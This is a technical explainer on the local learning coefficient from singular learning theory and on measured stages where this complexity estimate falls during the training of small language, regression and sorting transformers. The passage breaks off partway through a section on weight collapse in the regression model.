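# Training stages in which a transformer's estimated complexity falls

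## What does it mean to say that a network's complexity fell during training?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a measure of the complexity of a trained neural network. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Researchers who estimate the LLC at intervals while a small transformer trains usually find that it rises as the network gets better at its task. In some stretches, though, the estimate falls while the network's error hardly changes, which suggests that the network has become simpler. Whether it has depends on what the LLC measures and how researchers estimate it.

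### Networks, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with a long list w of d adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss, ℓ(w), measures how badly the network predicts on average. For a language model, the loss on each prediction is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the word that came next. For a regression model, it is the squared difference between the prediction and the answer. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of examples and changes w slightly in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Over a run, w traces a path through a d-dimensional space, and the loss is the height of a landscape over that space. Researchers save copies of w along the path, called checkpoints, so that they can later measure the network as it was at step 1,000 or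 step 100,000.

A transformer is a network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be word fragments or encoded numbers. An embedding turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position of the sequence. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over the positions so far and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the stream. Many transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons, which transform each position separately. The unembedding, a matrix, then turns the final residual vector into a prediction.

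Many designs put layer normalization in front of these components. It takes a vector with coordinates x_i, computes their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and outputs

y_i = g_i (x_i − μ)/σ + b_i.

Each coordinate i has a learned gain g_i, which papers often call the layer-norm weight, and a learned bias b_i. If g_i reaches zero, the output is b_i whatever the value of x_i, so the next component receives no information through that coordinate.

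Much of the evidence on falling complexity comes from two small transformers. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about 3 million parameters and a regression model with about 50,000 for *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). The regression model receives pairs of inputs and outputs from a linear function and has to predict the output for a new input. Researchers call this task in-context linear regression because the function changes with each sequence, so the model can only work it out from the examples in that sequence.

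### Counting the low-loss parameters

Suppose that w* is a local minimum, a point with no lower loss nearby. Allow a small tolerance ε, and collect all the parameter settings in a ball around w* whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than ε. Call the volume of that set V(ε). As ε shrinks, so does the volume, and the LLC is the rate at which it does so. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through a law that they adapt from Watanabe:

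V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here λ is the LLC, a positive rational number; m is the local multiplicity, a positive integer; and c is a constant. The loss is the population loss, the average over the whole data distribution, so the LLC depends on the data as well as the weights. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is proportional to ε^λ, so multiplying the tolerance by a multiplies the volume by a^λ.

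We can calculate λ by hand for a few simple losses. For example, ℓ = w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has its minimum at the origin. The parameter settings with loss below ε form a ball of radius √ε and volume (4/3)π ε^(3/2), so λ = 3/2, with each of the three coordinates contributing 1/2.

If we delete the last term, the loss no longer depends on w₃. The low-loss set becomes a cylinder, with a disc of area πε in the first two coordinates and a fixed length in the third. Its volume is proportional to ε, so λ = 1, and the LLC is 1/2 lower than when the loss depended on w₃.

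Between full use and no use lie other cases. If a coordinate enters the loss as w₃⁴, it can range over a width proportional to ε^(1/4) instead of ε^(1/2), and it contributes 1/4. The loss still depends on it, only more weakly near the minimum. Terms can also multiply. With ℓ = w₁²w₂⁴ the loss is zero along both axes, the low-loss set hugs them in the shape of a cross, and λ is only 1/4. (The multiplicity m matters when factors tie: w₁²w₂² has λ = 1/2 and m = 2.)

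| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Factor by which the volume shrinks when the tolerance shrinks 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3/2 | 1,000,000 |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | 1 | 10,000 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 1 | 10,000 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 100 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 10 |

The general name for directions along which the loss changes slowly or not at all is degeneracy. More degeneracy means a lower LLC.

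### Why the LLC is not curvature

The LLC is the exponent of ε in the volume of the low-loss set, so it is misleading to describe a low LLC as "basin broadness", as some introductions do. Adding coefficients to the first example gives ℓ = aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃², whose low-loss set is an ellipsoid with volume (4/3)π ε^(3/2)/√(abc). Making a, b and c a thousand times smaller reduces the curvature and makes the valley far broader, but the exponent is still 3/2 because the coefficients affect only the constant multiplying ε^(3/2).

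The usual measures of curvature come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. These measures can also be the same when the LLCs differ. The Hessian at the origin is zero for both w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴, although their LLCs differ by a factor of two. Hoogland and colleagues computed Hessian statistics throughout the training of their regression model and did not find the clear stage boundaries that the LLC curve showed.

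A measure that ignores curvature is useful because, in many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next changes the curvature without changing the function. The LLC also stays the same. Lau and colleagues prove that this holds for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates that preserves the loss. Locally, such a change multiplies volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, and constant factors cannot alter the exponent with which volume scales. The proof needs the limit ε → 0, because at any fixed tolerance the volume does change.

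There is therefore a true fall in the LLC only if the loss stops depending on some direction in parameter space, or comes to depend on it only at a higher order. A parameter whose effect on the loss becomes a thousand times smaller but stays quadratic still contributes 1/2 to the LLC.

### In what sense this is complexity

Lau and colleagues justify the word "complexity" by counting bits. Picking the low-loss set out of the surrounding ball takes −log₂(V(ε)/V₀) bits, where V(ε) is the volume of the set and V₀ is the volume of the ball. A smaller set takes more bits because the parameters must be specified more precisely. Halving an already small tolerance ε adds about λ bits, where λ is the LLC. A network with an LLC of 100 therefore needs about 100 more bits each time the tolerance is halved, compared with about 80 for a network with an LLC of 80.

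The definition also agrees with parameter counting when a model is regular, meaning that each parameter setting gives a different distribution and the loss is quadratic around its minimum. In that case λ = d/2, where d is the number of parameters. Neural networks are not regular, and their LLC can be much lower than d/2. One can think of 2λ as an effective number of parameters, where a parameter may count as a fraction.

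The LLC measures complexity relative to a particular architecture, which need not match the complexity of the task or of the function learned. Lau and colleagues illustrate this in reply to a criticism by Joar Skalse. They construct a model with one parameter, f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. At w = 0 the model computes the lookup table, and small changes in w alter its output only at the eighth order, so the squared error grows like w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. At w = 1 the model computes the identity, the output responds to w at first order, and the LLC is 1/2. The lookup table is therefore simpler by this measure. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived, since the weights of a real network act more like the source code of an algorithm than like a dial between two ready-made ones. They think the LLC may track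 something less dependent on the architecture in neural networks, but this remains a conjecture. A fall in the LLC therefore means that the network has moved to parameters that need less precise specification, but separate evidence is needed to show that it now runs a simpler algorithm.

Some evidence suggests that the LLC reflects differences that matter. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR10 set of small pictures. They varied the learning rate, batch size and optimizer momentum one at a time, with five random seeds for each setting. The training loss went to zero in most runs, but the estimated LLC still varied. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower estimate and with higher accuracy on unseen pictures. This is a correlation between runs, and because nobody knows the true LLC of a ResNet, only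 the ordering of the estimates is informative.

### The free energy formula

The LLC has its firmest role in Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all parameter settings and revises it as data come in. Let ℓ_n be the average loss on n samples and φ the prior, the distribution before any data. The free energy of a region W* around w* is

F_n(W*) = −log ∫ exp(−nℓ_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

with the integral taken over W*. The lower the free energy of a region, the more probability it holds. Watanabe's formula gives its size for large n:

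F_n(W*) ≈ nℓ_n(w*) + λ(w*) log n,

up to terms of order log log n.

The log n term comes from the volume law. The ratio of exp(−nℓ_n(w)) to its value at w* is close to 1 where the loss exceeds that of w* by less than about 1/n, and falls toward 0 as the loss grows beyond that. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−nℓ_n(w*)) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is approximately nℓ_n(w*) + λ log n.

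A region can gain probability by fitting the data well or by being degenerate, and the relative weight of the two depends on the number of samples, n. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one minimum has loss 0.50 and LLC 10, while another has loss 0.49 and LLC 30. With 1,000 samples, the second minimum's better fit lowers its free energy by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 relative to the first, but its extra complexity raises it by 20 × log 1,000, or about 138, so the simpler minimum has the lower free energy. Above about 19,800 samples, the more complex and more accurate minimum does. Because n grows faster than log n, the minimum with the lower loss always has the lower free energy once n is large enough.

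The formula is the source of the usual expectation that a network moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones as it trains, with the LLC rising each time the loss drops. But the formula describes Bayesian inference on a growing sample, which is a different process from training by gradient steps. Hoogland and colleagues treat the link between the two as an analogy, supported so far by work on small autoencoders in which both processes jumped suddenly between solutions and the estimated LLC jumped at the same time. A fall in the LLC while the loss barely changes is compatible with the formula but doesn't fit the expected pattern of the LLC rising as the loss drops.

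### How researchers estimate the LLC

Nobody can compute V(ε) for a network with thousands or millions of parameters. The estimator of Lau and colleagues works from the free energy instead. They define a probability distribution over parameters, the localized Gibbs posterior, that favours low loss and closeness to w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβℓ_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss counts, and the localization strength γ sets how strongly the distribution holds to w*. The estimated LLC is

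λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓ_n(w)] − ℓ_n(w*)),

where E is the average over this distribution. In words: disturb the parameters at random, in a way that respects the loss, and see how much worse the network gets on average. In a degenerate landscape many disturbances cost nothing and the estimate is low.

A single coordinate with loss aw² shows why the estimate depends on the exponent and not the curvature. Without γ, the sampling distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2nβa). The average excess loss is a times that variance, or 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 for any positive a. A larger a raises the loss at a given distance from the minimum but also keeps the samples closer to it, and the two effects cancel exactly. The same calculation for aw⁴ gives 1/4. With γ included, the cancellation is exact only in the limit where the pull toward w* is weak compared with the pull of the loss. This is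 one of several reasons an estimate can differ from the true LLC.

For a real network, the average has no closed form, so researchers approximate it with stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. They follow these steps at each checkpoint.

1. Copy the checkpoint's parameters. The original is w*, and the copy is the starting point of a chain.
2. Draw a batch of m examples, and compute the copy's loss on the batch and the gradient of that loss, ∇ℓ_m(w).
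3. Record the loss. Strictly the estimator calls for the loss on all n samples, but the batch loss is an unbiased stand-in and costs nothing extra.
4. Change w by −(η/2)[nβ∇ℓ_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] and add Gaussian noise of variance η to every coordinate, where η is the step size. The gradient term moves w downhill, the γ term draws it back toward w*, and the noise keeps it from settling.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for hundreds or thousands of steps, and discard an early portion (the burn-in) if the recorded loss is still climbing there.
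6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ. Run several chains and average those too.

Researchers have to choose the sampling settings. Theory recommends β = 1/log n, but Hoogland and colleagues sample at a higher temperature. For their regression model, they use a data set of 2²⁰ samples and set nβ to 66.7, whereas the theoretical value would be about 75,600. A very large nβ requires a smaller step size, and the gradient then dominates the noise and the chains take too long to cover the neighbourhood. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the same practical reason for departing from the theoretical temperature, which is that SGLD behaves better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses yet other values for a later regression transformer.

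| Network | Chains | Steps per chain | Burn-in | nβ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, Hoogland and colleagues | 20 | 200 | – | 21.7 | 100 |
| Regression model, Hoogland and colleagues | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 66.7 | 13.3 |
| Regression model, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* | 8 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 30 | 0.01 |

The localization strengths for the two regression models differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Estimates from different studies are not on the same scale, so comparisons are safest between checkpoints of a single run with the settings held fixed.

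Deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, are the best test of the method's accuracy because a theorem published by Miki Aoyagi in 2024 gives their exact learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues randomly generated hundreds of these networks, with about a thousand to 100 million parameters, and their estimates closely matched the theoretical values. The estimates still matched when they first had to find the minimum by ordinary training. *From Global to Local* (2025) used the same kind of network to compare samplers and found that variants of SGLD with adaptive step sizes did best. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, a 2025 paper that measures local volume by another route, criticizes the SGLD method because its chains need many passes through the data to settle.

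These successes do not guarantee that the method works for a transformer halfway through training. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the version with a γ term converges to the true LLC under conditions on γ that they leave open. The LLC is also defined only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not at one. Hoogland and colleagues apply the formula at every checkpoint anyway, and report that the estimates are stable as long as γ is strong enough. This stability is reassuring, but there is no exact value for such a network to check the estimates against.

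### From a curve to stages

Estimating the LLC at each checkpoint gives a curve over training time. Hoogland and colleagues divide this curve into stages at its plateaus, where it briefly levels off. The idea comes from the free energy picture. If learning is a series of moves from one region of parameter space to another, the estimate should level off while the network is in a region and change while it is between regions. They expect the moves to be more gradual in larger models than in toy ones, but with the plateaus still visible.

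The researchers reset the random seed at every checkpoint, so that each estimate uses the same sequence of batches and the same injected noise. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. They then fit a light Gaussian-process smoother and differentiate the result with respect to the logarithm of training time. A plateau is a point where the absolute value of this derivative has a local minimum and lies below a small threshold.

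Because the derivative is taken with respect to the logarithm of the training step, the same change per step produces a derivative a hundred times larger at step 100,000 than at step 1,000. A slow change late in training can therefore count as a stage, while the same slope early on would be classed as a pause. The number of stages also depends on the threshold, the spacing of the checkpoints and the precision of the estimates. Stage boundaries are useful for dividing a run, but it would be a mistake to read them as sharp events inside the network.

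A stage is a stretch of training between two plateaus, and a fall is a stage over which the estimated LLC decreases. Hoogland and colleagues found five stages in each of their two runs and numbered them LM1 to LM5 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression model. LM3, LR3 and LR4 are falls, and the other seven stages are rises.

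## In which transformers has a fall been measured, and how large was it?

The three falls that Hoogland and colleagues found differ greatly in size. In their regression model, the estimated LLC rises by about 170 over the first 40,000 training steps, then falls by 56, about a third of that rise, over the next 280,000. In their language model, it falls by 1.57, about 3% of the preceding rise, then starts rising again. The estimate also falls in other regression transformers and in small transformers that sort lists of numbers, but at least one simple transformer learns its task without a fall.

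### The two training runs

The language model has 3,355,016 parameters in two layers of eight attention heads each, with no multilayer perceptrons. Hoogland and colleagues chose this design because earlier researchers had already worked out much of what such a model learns. They trained it on text from the Pile, a large public collection of documents, using a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Training ran for 50,000 steps on batches of 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens in total. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, stayed constant, and the optimizer applied weight decay, which pulls all the weights toward zero.

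The regression model is much smaller, with 51,717 parameters in two layers of four heads each, plus multilayer perceptrons. For each training sequence, the researchers drew a vector **t** of four numbers from a standard normal distribution, which they call the task. They then drew up to eight inputs x_k of the same dimension and computed the outputs

y_k = **t** · x_k + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.125. The model has to predict each y_k from x_k and the pairs that came before it. It trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. There was no weight decay here. The learning rate climbed in a straight line for the first half of training and came down in the second half.

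Each model made a single pass through its data, so neither could memorize a small training set through repetition.

### Ten stages, three falls

| Stage | Training steps | Change in estimated LLC | What the researchers saw the model learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | rise | which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | rise | common sequences of three or four tokens; use of position |
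| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | some heads begin attending to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | rise | copying patterns from earlier in the text |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | rise | no significant change found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | rise | the best prediction that ignores earlier pairs |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | rise (about 170 for LR1 and LR2 together) | using the earlier pairs to predict |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −12.3 | slightly better predictions on typical sequences |
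| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −44.1 | slightly better predictions on typical sequences |
| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | rise | no significant change found |

The last column comes from measurements that don't involve the LLC. For example, for LM1, Hoogland and colleagues counted how often each token follows every other token in the training data and compared these frequencies with the model's predictions. The match was closest around step 900, which is also where the LLC curve first plateaus. For LR1, they tracked the average squared prediction. A model that ignores the earlier pairs does best by always answering zero, because the tasks average to zero. Just after the stage ended, the average squared prediction dropped to 0.1, which is less than the variance of the noise.

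In the regression model, the falls begin at the boundary between LR2 and LR3, which is clearly visible in the loss curve as the end of a period of rapid improvement. During the two falls, the model still gets a little better on typical sequences, but it gets worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many of its layer-norm gains go to zero.

### How large the regression falls are

Most of the regression model's fall happens in LR4, where the estimate drops 3.6 times as much as in LR3 over a little more than twice as many steps. The estimate rises by about 4.3 per thousand steps over LR1 and LR2, then falls by about 0.2 per thousand over LR3 and LR4, around a twentieth of the speed. This slowness is easy to miss in the usual plots, which have a logarithmic time axis. LR4 takes up 194,000 steps, well over a third of the whole run, but its fall looks steep because training time increases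 only 2.5-fold during it.

Taken at face value, a fall of 56 means that specifying the parameters takes 56 fewer bits each time the loss tolerance is halved. Equivalently, the model has 113 fewer effective parameters, out of nearly 52,000 actual ones. A regular model with as many parameters would have the maximum possible LLC, about 25,900, so even the full rise of 170 is less than 1% of the maximum. The absolute values of the estimates are uncertain, so the ratio of the fall to the rise is a safer description than these conversions.

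The two models' estimates are also on different scales, so we can't conclude that LR4 is 28 times as large as LM3 in absolute terms. Relative to the preceding rise, the two regression falls together are about ten times as large as LM3.

The falls during LR3 and LR4 are both larger than the noise in the estimates. When Hoogland and colleagues repeated the estimation on the regression model with different random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. The difference between two independent estimates would therefore have a standard deviation of about 5.9. The fall during LR4 is more than seven times that, and the fall during LR3 is about twice that. The two endpoints of LR3 would be rather weak evidence on their own, but the researchers saved a checkpoint at least every 5,000 steps, and the curve declines across the roughly 17 checkpoints inside LR3 and the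 nearly 40 inside LR4.

Five regression models, trained from seeds that gave them different initial weights and batch orders, all went through LR1 to LR5 with very little variation. The falls are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one initialization, but they could still have a cause that the five runs share, such as the architecture, the learning-rate schedule or the estimator.

The rising learning rate might have contributed to the regression model's fall. The rate peaked at step 250,000, so it was still increasing throughout LR3 and for almost two thirds of LR4. Among the image classifiers that Lau and colleagues trained, those with higher learning rates ended with lower LLC estimates. The regression runs all followed the same schedule, so comparing them cannot establish whether it had this effect. Weight decay cannot be responsible, because the model was trained without it.

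The falls in the regression transformer also involved more than a general flattening of the loss landscape. Hoogland and colleagues tracked the curvature of the loss over the same run, using the trace and the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian. Curvature started to fall at around step 20,000, while the estimated LLC was still rising. Both then fell through most of LR3. Curvature began to rise again at about step 120,000, just before LR4, and the loss was becoming more sharply curved in its steepest directions during LR4, when the estimated LLC had the larger and faster of its two falls.

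### The small fall in the language model

The fall in LM3 is much less impressive. It is only 1.57 over 2,000 steps, and could easily be dismissed as noise. The best reason to take it seriously is that Hoogland and colleagues trained this model with five seeds too, and found the sequence LM1 to LM4 in every run. The runs agree less later in training. In three of the five, the plateau-finding procedure splits LM5 into further stages, but the estimates are so noisy by then that the researchers draw no conclusions from the split.

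What makes LM3 odd is that the model is building something at the time. Over LM3 and LM4 it forms an induction circuit, a pair of cooperating attention heads that lets it continue a pattern it has seen earlier in the text. Suppose that a name made of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley" has already appeared once. The circuit helps the model to complete the name the next time it sees "D", and it works in two steps:

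1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the token just before. At the first "urs", it records in the residual stream that the preceding token was "D".
2. An induction head in the second layer is active when "D" appears again. It looks for an earlier position whose record says "preceded by D", finds the "urs" there, and raises the probability that "urs" comes next.

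Hoogland and colleagues measured the two parts separately. To find previous-token heads, they fed the model 10,000 random sequences and recorded how strongly each head attended from the last token to the one before it. This score rose over LM3 and LM4 for two heads in the first layer. To find induction heads, they placed the same token twice in a random sequence and recorded how strongly each head attended from the second occurrence back to the first. That score rose during LM4 for two heads in the second layer. At the same time, the model got better at predicting late tokens relative to early ones, which is the usual sign of in-context learning.

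So the estimated LLC falls while the first half of the circuit is forming and rises while the second half is. One would expect new parts of a circuit to add complexity, as they apparently do in LM4, and the researchers don't know why LM3 is different. They suggest only that the fall may have to do with interaction between heads, and they leave this for others to investigate.

A small calculation shows how interaction between heads could lower a model's complexity while each head, measured alone, stays as complex as before. If two heads have a single weight each and the loss is w₁² + w₂², the LLC is 1, with 1/2 from each head. If the heads start to work together, so that only the sum of their weights matters, the loss becomes (w₁ + w₂)² and each head can cancel an error in the other. The weights with loss below ε then form a strip along the line w₁ = −w₂, with a width proportional to √ε, so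 the LLC falls to 1/2. Each head measured alone still has an LLC of 1/2, because the loss is still quadratic in either weight when the other is held fixed. There is no evidence that this is what happens in LM3.

One version of the paper was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. A later revision replaced "Drives" with "and" and softened the abstract. The new wording fits the evidence better, because the researchers had shown only that changes in the LLC and changes in the model tend to coincide, and they had not found this for LM5 and LR5. Even under the old title, they wrote that future work would have to establish a causal connection.

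### An earlier drop in the one-layer model

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model. Its estimated LLC drops between steps 400 and 900, much earlier than LM3. At the end of the drop, the model's predictions are closest to the two-token frequencies, and the model begins to benefit from information about each token's position and quickly gets better at common sequences. The two-layer model goes through the same changes at step 900, but its estimated LLC rises until then.

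This drop is a poor fit for the pattern of complexity falling after the model has learned its task, because the model is still learning the most basic statistics of the text. The researchers did not investigate the cause closely, but they note that a visible bump in the loss follows the drop, as in LM3.

The estimates for the one-layer model are also rougher, because they average 6 sampling chains, compared with 20 for the two-layer model, and use a step size three times as large. I would therefore treat this case as a reason to be careful with small or early drops, and as only weak evidence that one-layer models become simpler. It does show that an estimate can drop in a language model without an induction circuit, which needs heads in two successive layers.

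### Falls in single attention heads

An obvious next step is to ask which part of the language model becomes simpler. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, developed a method for this and applied it to the same kind of two-layer model. They change the LLC in two ways, which can be combined:

- The weight-refined LLC allows only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, to vary. The rest of the network stays fixed.
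- The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different data set from the one used in training, such as a collection of computer code.

The definition is otherwise the same. The estimator is also the same, except that the researchers discard the part of each SGLD step that would move other weights.

A head's refined LLC does seem to reflect what the head does. The weight-refined curves of the heads look alike early in training and then separate. When Wang and colleagues grouped the curves by shape with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched the functions they had assigned to the heads by other means. In the second layer, the heads with low final values carry out simple procedures, such as induction or matching brackets, while those with high values have memorized many multigrams, which are common combinations of tokens that need not be adjacent. Ranking the heads by the length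 of description each one needs would give roughly the same order.

The falls appear when the researchers look only at simple patterns. They generated text with a one-layer transformer, so the text contains the multigrams that one layer can predict but lacks the patterns that need two layers working together. They then estimated how much information each head of the two-layer model held about this text at each checkpoint. During LM3, the estimates started to fall for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second layer. In LM5, the second-layer estimates also began to fall, but by less.

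Wang and colleagues had predicted something like this. They expected the heads to begin jointly handling more complicated multigrams in LM3, displacing some of what they had learned about simple ones. The fall is easy to explain for the heads that become previous-token or induction heads, which help predict simple multigrams at step 8,500 but have other roles by the end of training. The fall in the first-layer multigram heads surprised the researchers more, because those heads still handle multigrams at the end. They took this as a sign that these heads had become part of a larger multigram circuit spanning both layers.

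The experiment supports the view that the heads reorganize during LM3 and that some of them lose information they used to hold. It doesn't show that these losses explain the fall in the whole model's LLC, though the timing fits. That fall is on ordinary training text, while the falls in the heads are on artificial text that leaves out much of what the model is learning at the time. A head that loses information about simple multigrams may be gaining information about complicated ones. The second-layer heads also move in the opposite direction during LM3. The gains and losses shouldn't be added up, because the heads' LLCs don't sum to the model's, as the calculation with two weights showed, and because the researchers trust only the order of their estimates, not the values.

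### A downturn in other regression transformers

The regression fall also appears in a larger model than the one in which Hoogland and colleagues first saw it. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses a transformer of the same general design with 2.65 million parameters, about fifty times as many as the first model. The inputs have eight dimensions instead of four, and each sequence contains 16 pairs. This model trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences, again without weight decay.

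The researchers also varied the number of tasks, M, by fixing a set of M task vectors in advance and picking one for each sequence. With a small M, the model can memorize the tasks and use the earlier pairs to identify the current one. With unlimited tasks, each sequence gets a new vector, and the best the model can do is a form of ridge regression, which fits a line to the earlier pairs while keeping the coefficients small. The researchers trained 24 models, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768 and one model with unlimited tasks.

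The estimated LLC falls late in training in all 24 runs, and the declines are roughly parallel. The fall therefore doesn't depend on whether the model memorizes tasks or learns a general method. The researchers think the same kind of collapse in the weights may cause it. They also computed LLC curves for three smaller versions of the transformer, which had embeddings of 128 or 256 dimensions instead of 512 and, in one case, a single head per layer. These curves behaved mostly the same way, with subtle differences.

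The curves may be less reliable when M is small, because the sampling chains for several of those models had not fully settled at the final checkpoint. However, the remaining drift was below 1% in most of the checkpoints the researchers examined.

For intermediate values of M, the models come closest to ridge regression partway through training and then turn toward memorizing their tasks. Their loss on new tasks therefore reaches a minimum and then rises. For the larger of these values, the minimum lies close to or inside the LLC downturn. It comes between 9,000 and 30,000 steps, or 9 to 31 million training sequences. In the first regression model, LR3 begins after about 10 million sequences. The fall seems to start after a similar amount of data in both models, but they differ in too many ways for more than a rough comparison.

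It also means that the downturn probably began while the learning rate was still rising, as LR3 did. The rate in these runs rose for the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. Separating the effect of the learning rate from that of training time would require comparing runs with different schedules.

The downturn can also hide other changes. For some of the lower intermediate values of M, the estimated LLC spikes at about the time when the loss on new tasks is lowest, as would be expected if the model replaces a simple general method with a more complex one that stores the tasks. For higher intermediate values, the model makes the same kind of switch, but the spike is weaker or missing. The researchers suspect that the downturn obscures it. The estimated LLC is a single number for the whole network, so if one part becomes more complex while others become simpler, the curve shows only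 the net change. The fall of 56 in the first regression model could likewise be the net result of a larger simplification and some growth in complexity elsewhere.

### Sorting lists

Some informal experiments with transformers that sort lists of numbers help narrow down when a fall occurs, because they vary the training conditions more widely. The basic model has one layer with two attention heads and layer normalization but no multilayer perceptrons, and it is trained with weight decay. It receives ten different whole numbers between 0 and 50 in random order, followed by a separator, and has to output them from smallest to largest.

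A version with only one head sorts perfectly after about 100 steps, but its estimated LLC does not fall until around step 1,000. With two heads, the fall begins at about the same time. At the peak of the LLC, both heads can pass on any number in the vocabulary, but as the LLC falls, each comes to handle mainly its own ranges of numbers.

| Sorting transformer | Estimated LLC | Division of numbers between heads |
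|---|---|---|
| One head | falls around step 1,000 | not possible |
| Two heads | starts to fall around step 1,000 | clear |
| Two heads, no layer normalization | peaks near step 27,000, then falls until step 60,000 | clear |
| Two heads, no weight decay | falls | weaker |
| Two heads, neither of these | peaks just before step 400, falls slowly until step 10,000, then rises slightly | weaker |
| Two heads, noisy training data | does not fall | absent |
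| Four heads | falls sharply around step 5,000 and slightly around step 100,000 | clear for two of the heads |

The runs without layer normalization are the most informative about what causes a fall. A network without layer-norm gains cannot lose complexity by shrinking them, so the estimated LLC must be able to fall in at least one other way. The comparison is imperfect because the two-head model learns far more slowly without layer normalization. It gains most of its accuracy late and gets only about 90% of the way to perfect sorting by step 60,000. Its fall therefore overlaps with learning, whereas the basic model's fall comes after learning has finished. The model with neither layer normalization nor weight decay avoids this problem because it reaches full accuracy, and its estimate also falls.

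The division of labour among heads could explain only part of the fall. A head that handles fewer numbers seems simpler than one that handles them all, and in the run with noisy data, the heads do not divide the numbers and the estimate does not fall. But the estimate also falls, if less strongly, in the one-head model, where there are no other heads to divide the numbers with. During that fall, the pattern of what the head copies becomes more regular, and the matrices that describe the head's behaviour drop in rank, meaning that fewer independent directions can describe them. The size of the fall also doesn't track how cleanly the heads specialize across the different versions.

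The run with noisy data shows that a network can reorganize without its LLC falling. Its two heads become roughly the negatives of each other, and the rank of their matrices drops after about 2,400 steps, but the LLC curve shows no corresponding change. In a related transformer that learns to compute running totals instead of sorting, the estimated LLC never falls. It rises, then levels off as accuracy reaches 100%. This model's attention patterns go straight to their final form, without first forming the messy patterns that the sorting models later simplify.

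## What changes inside the regression model, and can that account for the fall?

While the estimated LLC of the regression model falls during LR3 and LR4, many of the model's weights shrink toward zero. Hoogland and colleagues call this collapse and conjecture that it explains part of the fall. They reason that a weight multiplied by zero can take any value without changing the output, so a component that vanishes frees other weights and lowers the LLC. This explanation works for some parts of the model, but small worked examples give little or no fall for the final layer normalization, which collapses most clearly.

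### What collapses, and when

Each token in this model starts as a list of five numbers. An input token holds a zero followed by the four coordinates of x_k, and an output token holds y_k followed by four zeros. The embedding is a 64-by-5 matrix that maps each list to a vector in the 64-dimensional residual stream. The matrix scales its input by some factor along each of five perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank.

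One of the embedding's five singular values becomes much smaller than the rest. Its direction accounts for 2.9% of the variance in the residual stream just after the embedding, compared with about 24% for each of the other four, and its share roughly halves by the end of training. The model represents inputs and outputs in the same four dimensions, without a separate direction for y_k. It can still tell them apart by position, because they alternate. Hoogland and colleagues put the start of this change in the second half of LR2, but the caption to their plot gives the share as 3% when LR2 begins, so the direction may have been weak from early on.

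The positional encoding changes in a similar way. It consists of 16 learned vectors, one for each position in the sequence, which the model adds to the embedded tokens. Some of its singular values shrink from the second half of LR2 into LR3. Over the same period, its subspace lines up with the embedding's, so the two together fill fewer dimensions of the residual stream.

The researchers tracked the attention heads with two scores. The first measures how widely a head spreads its attention. It is the entropy −Σ α_j log₂ α_j divided by log₂ k, where α_j is the share of attention that goes to position j and k is the number of positions the head can see. The score is 1 if the head attends equally to every position and 0 if it attends to only one. A head that splits its attention equally between two of eight positions scores 1/3. The second score measures how much the attention pattern varies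 from sequence to sequence.

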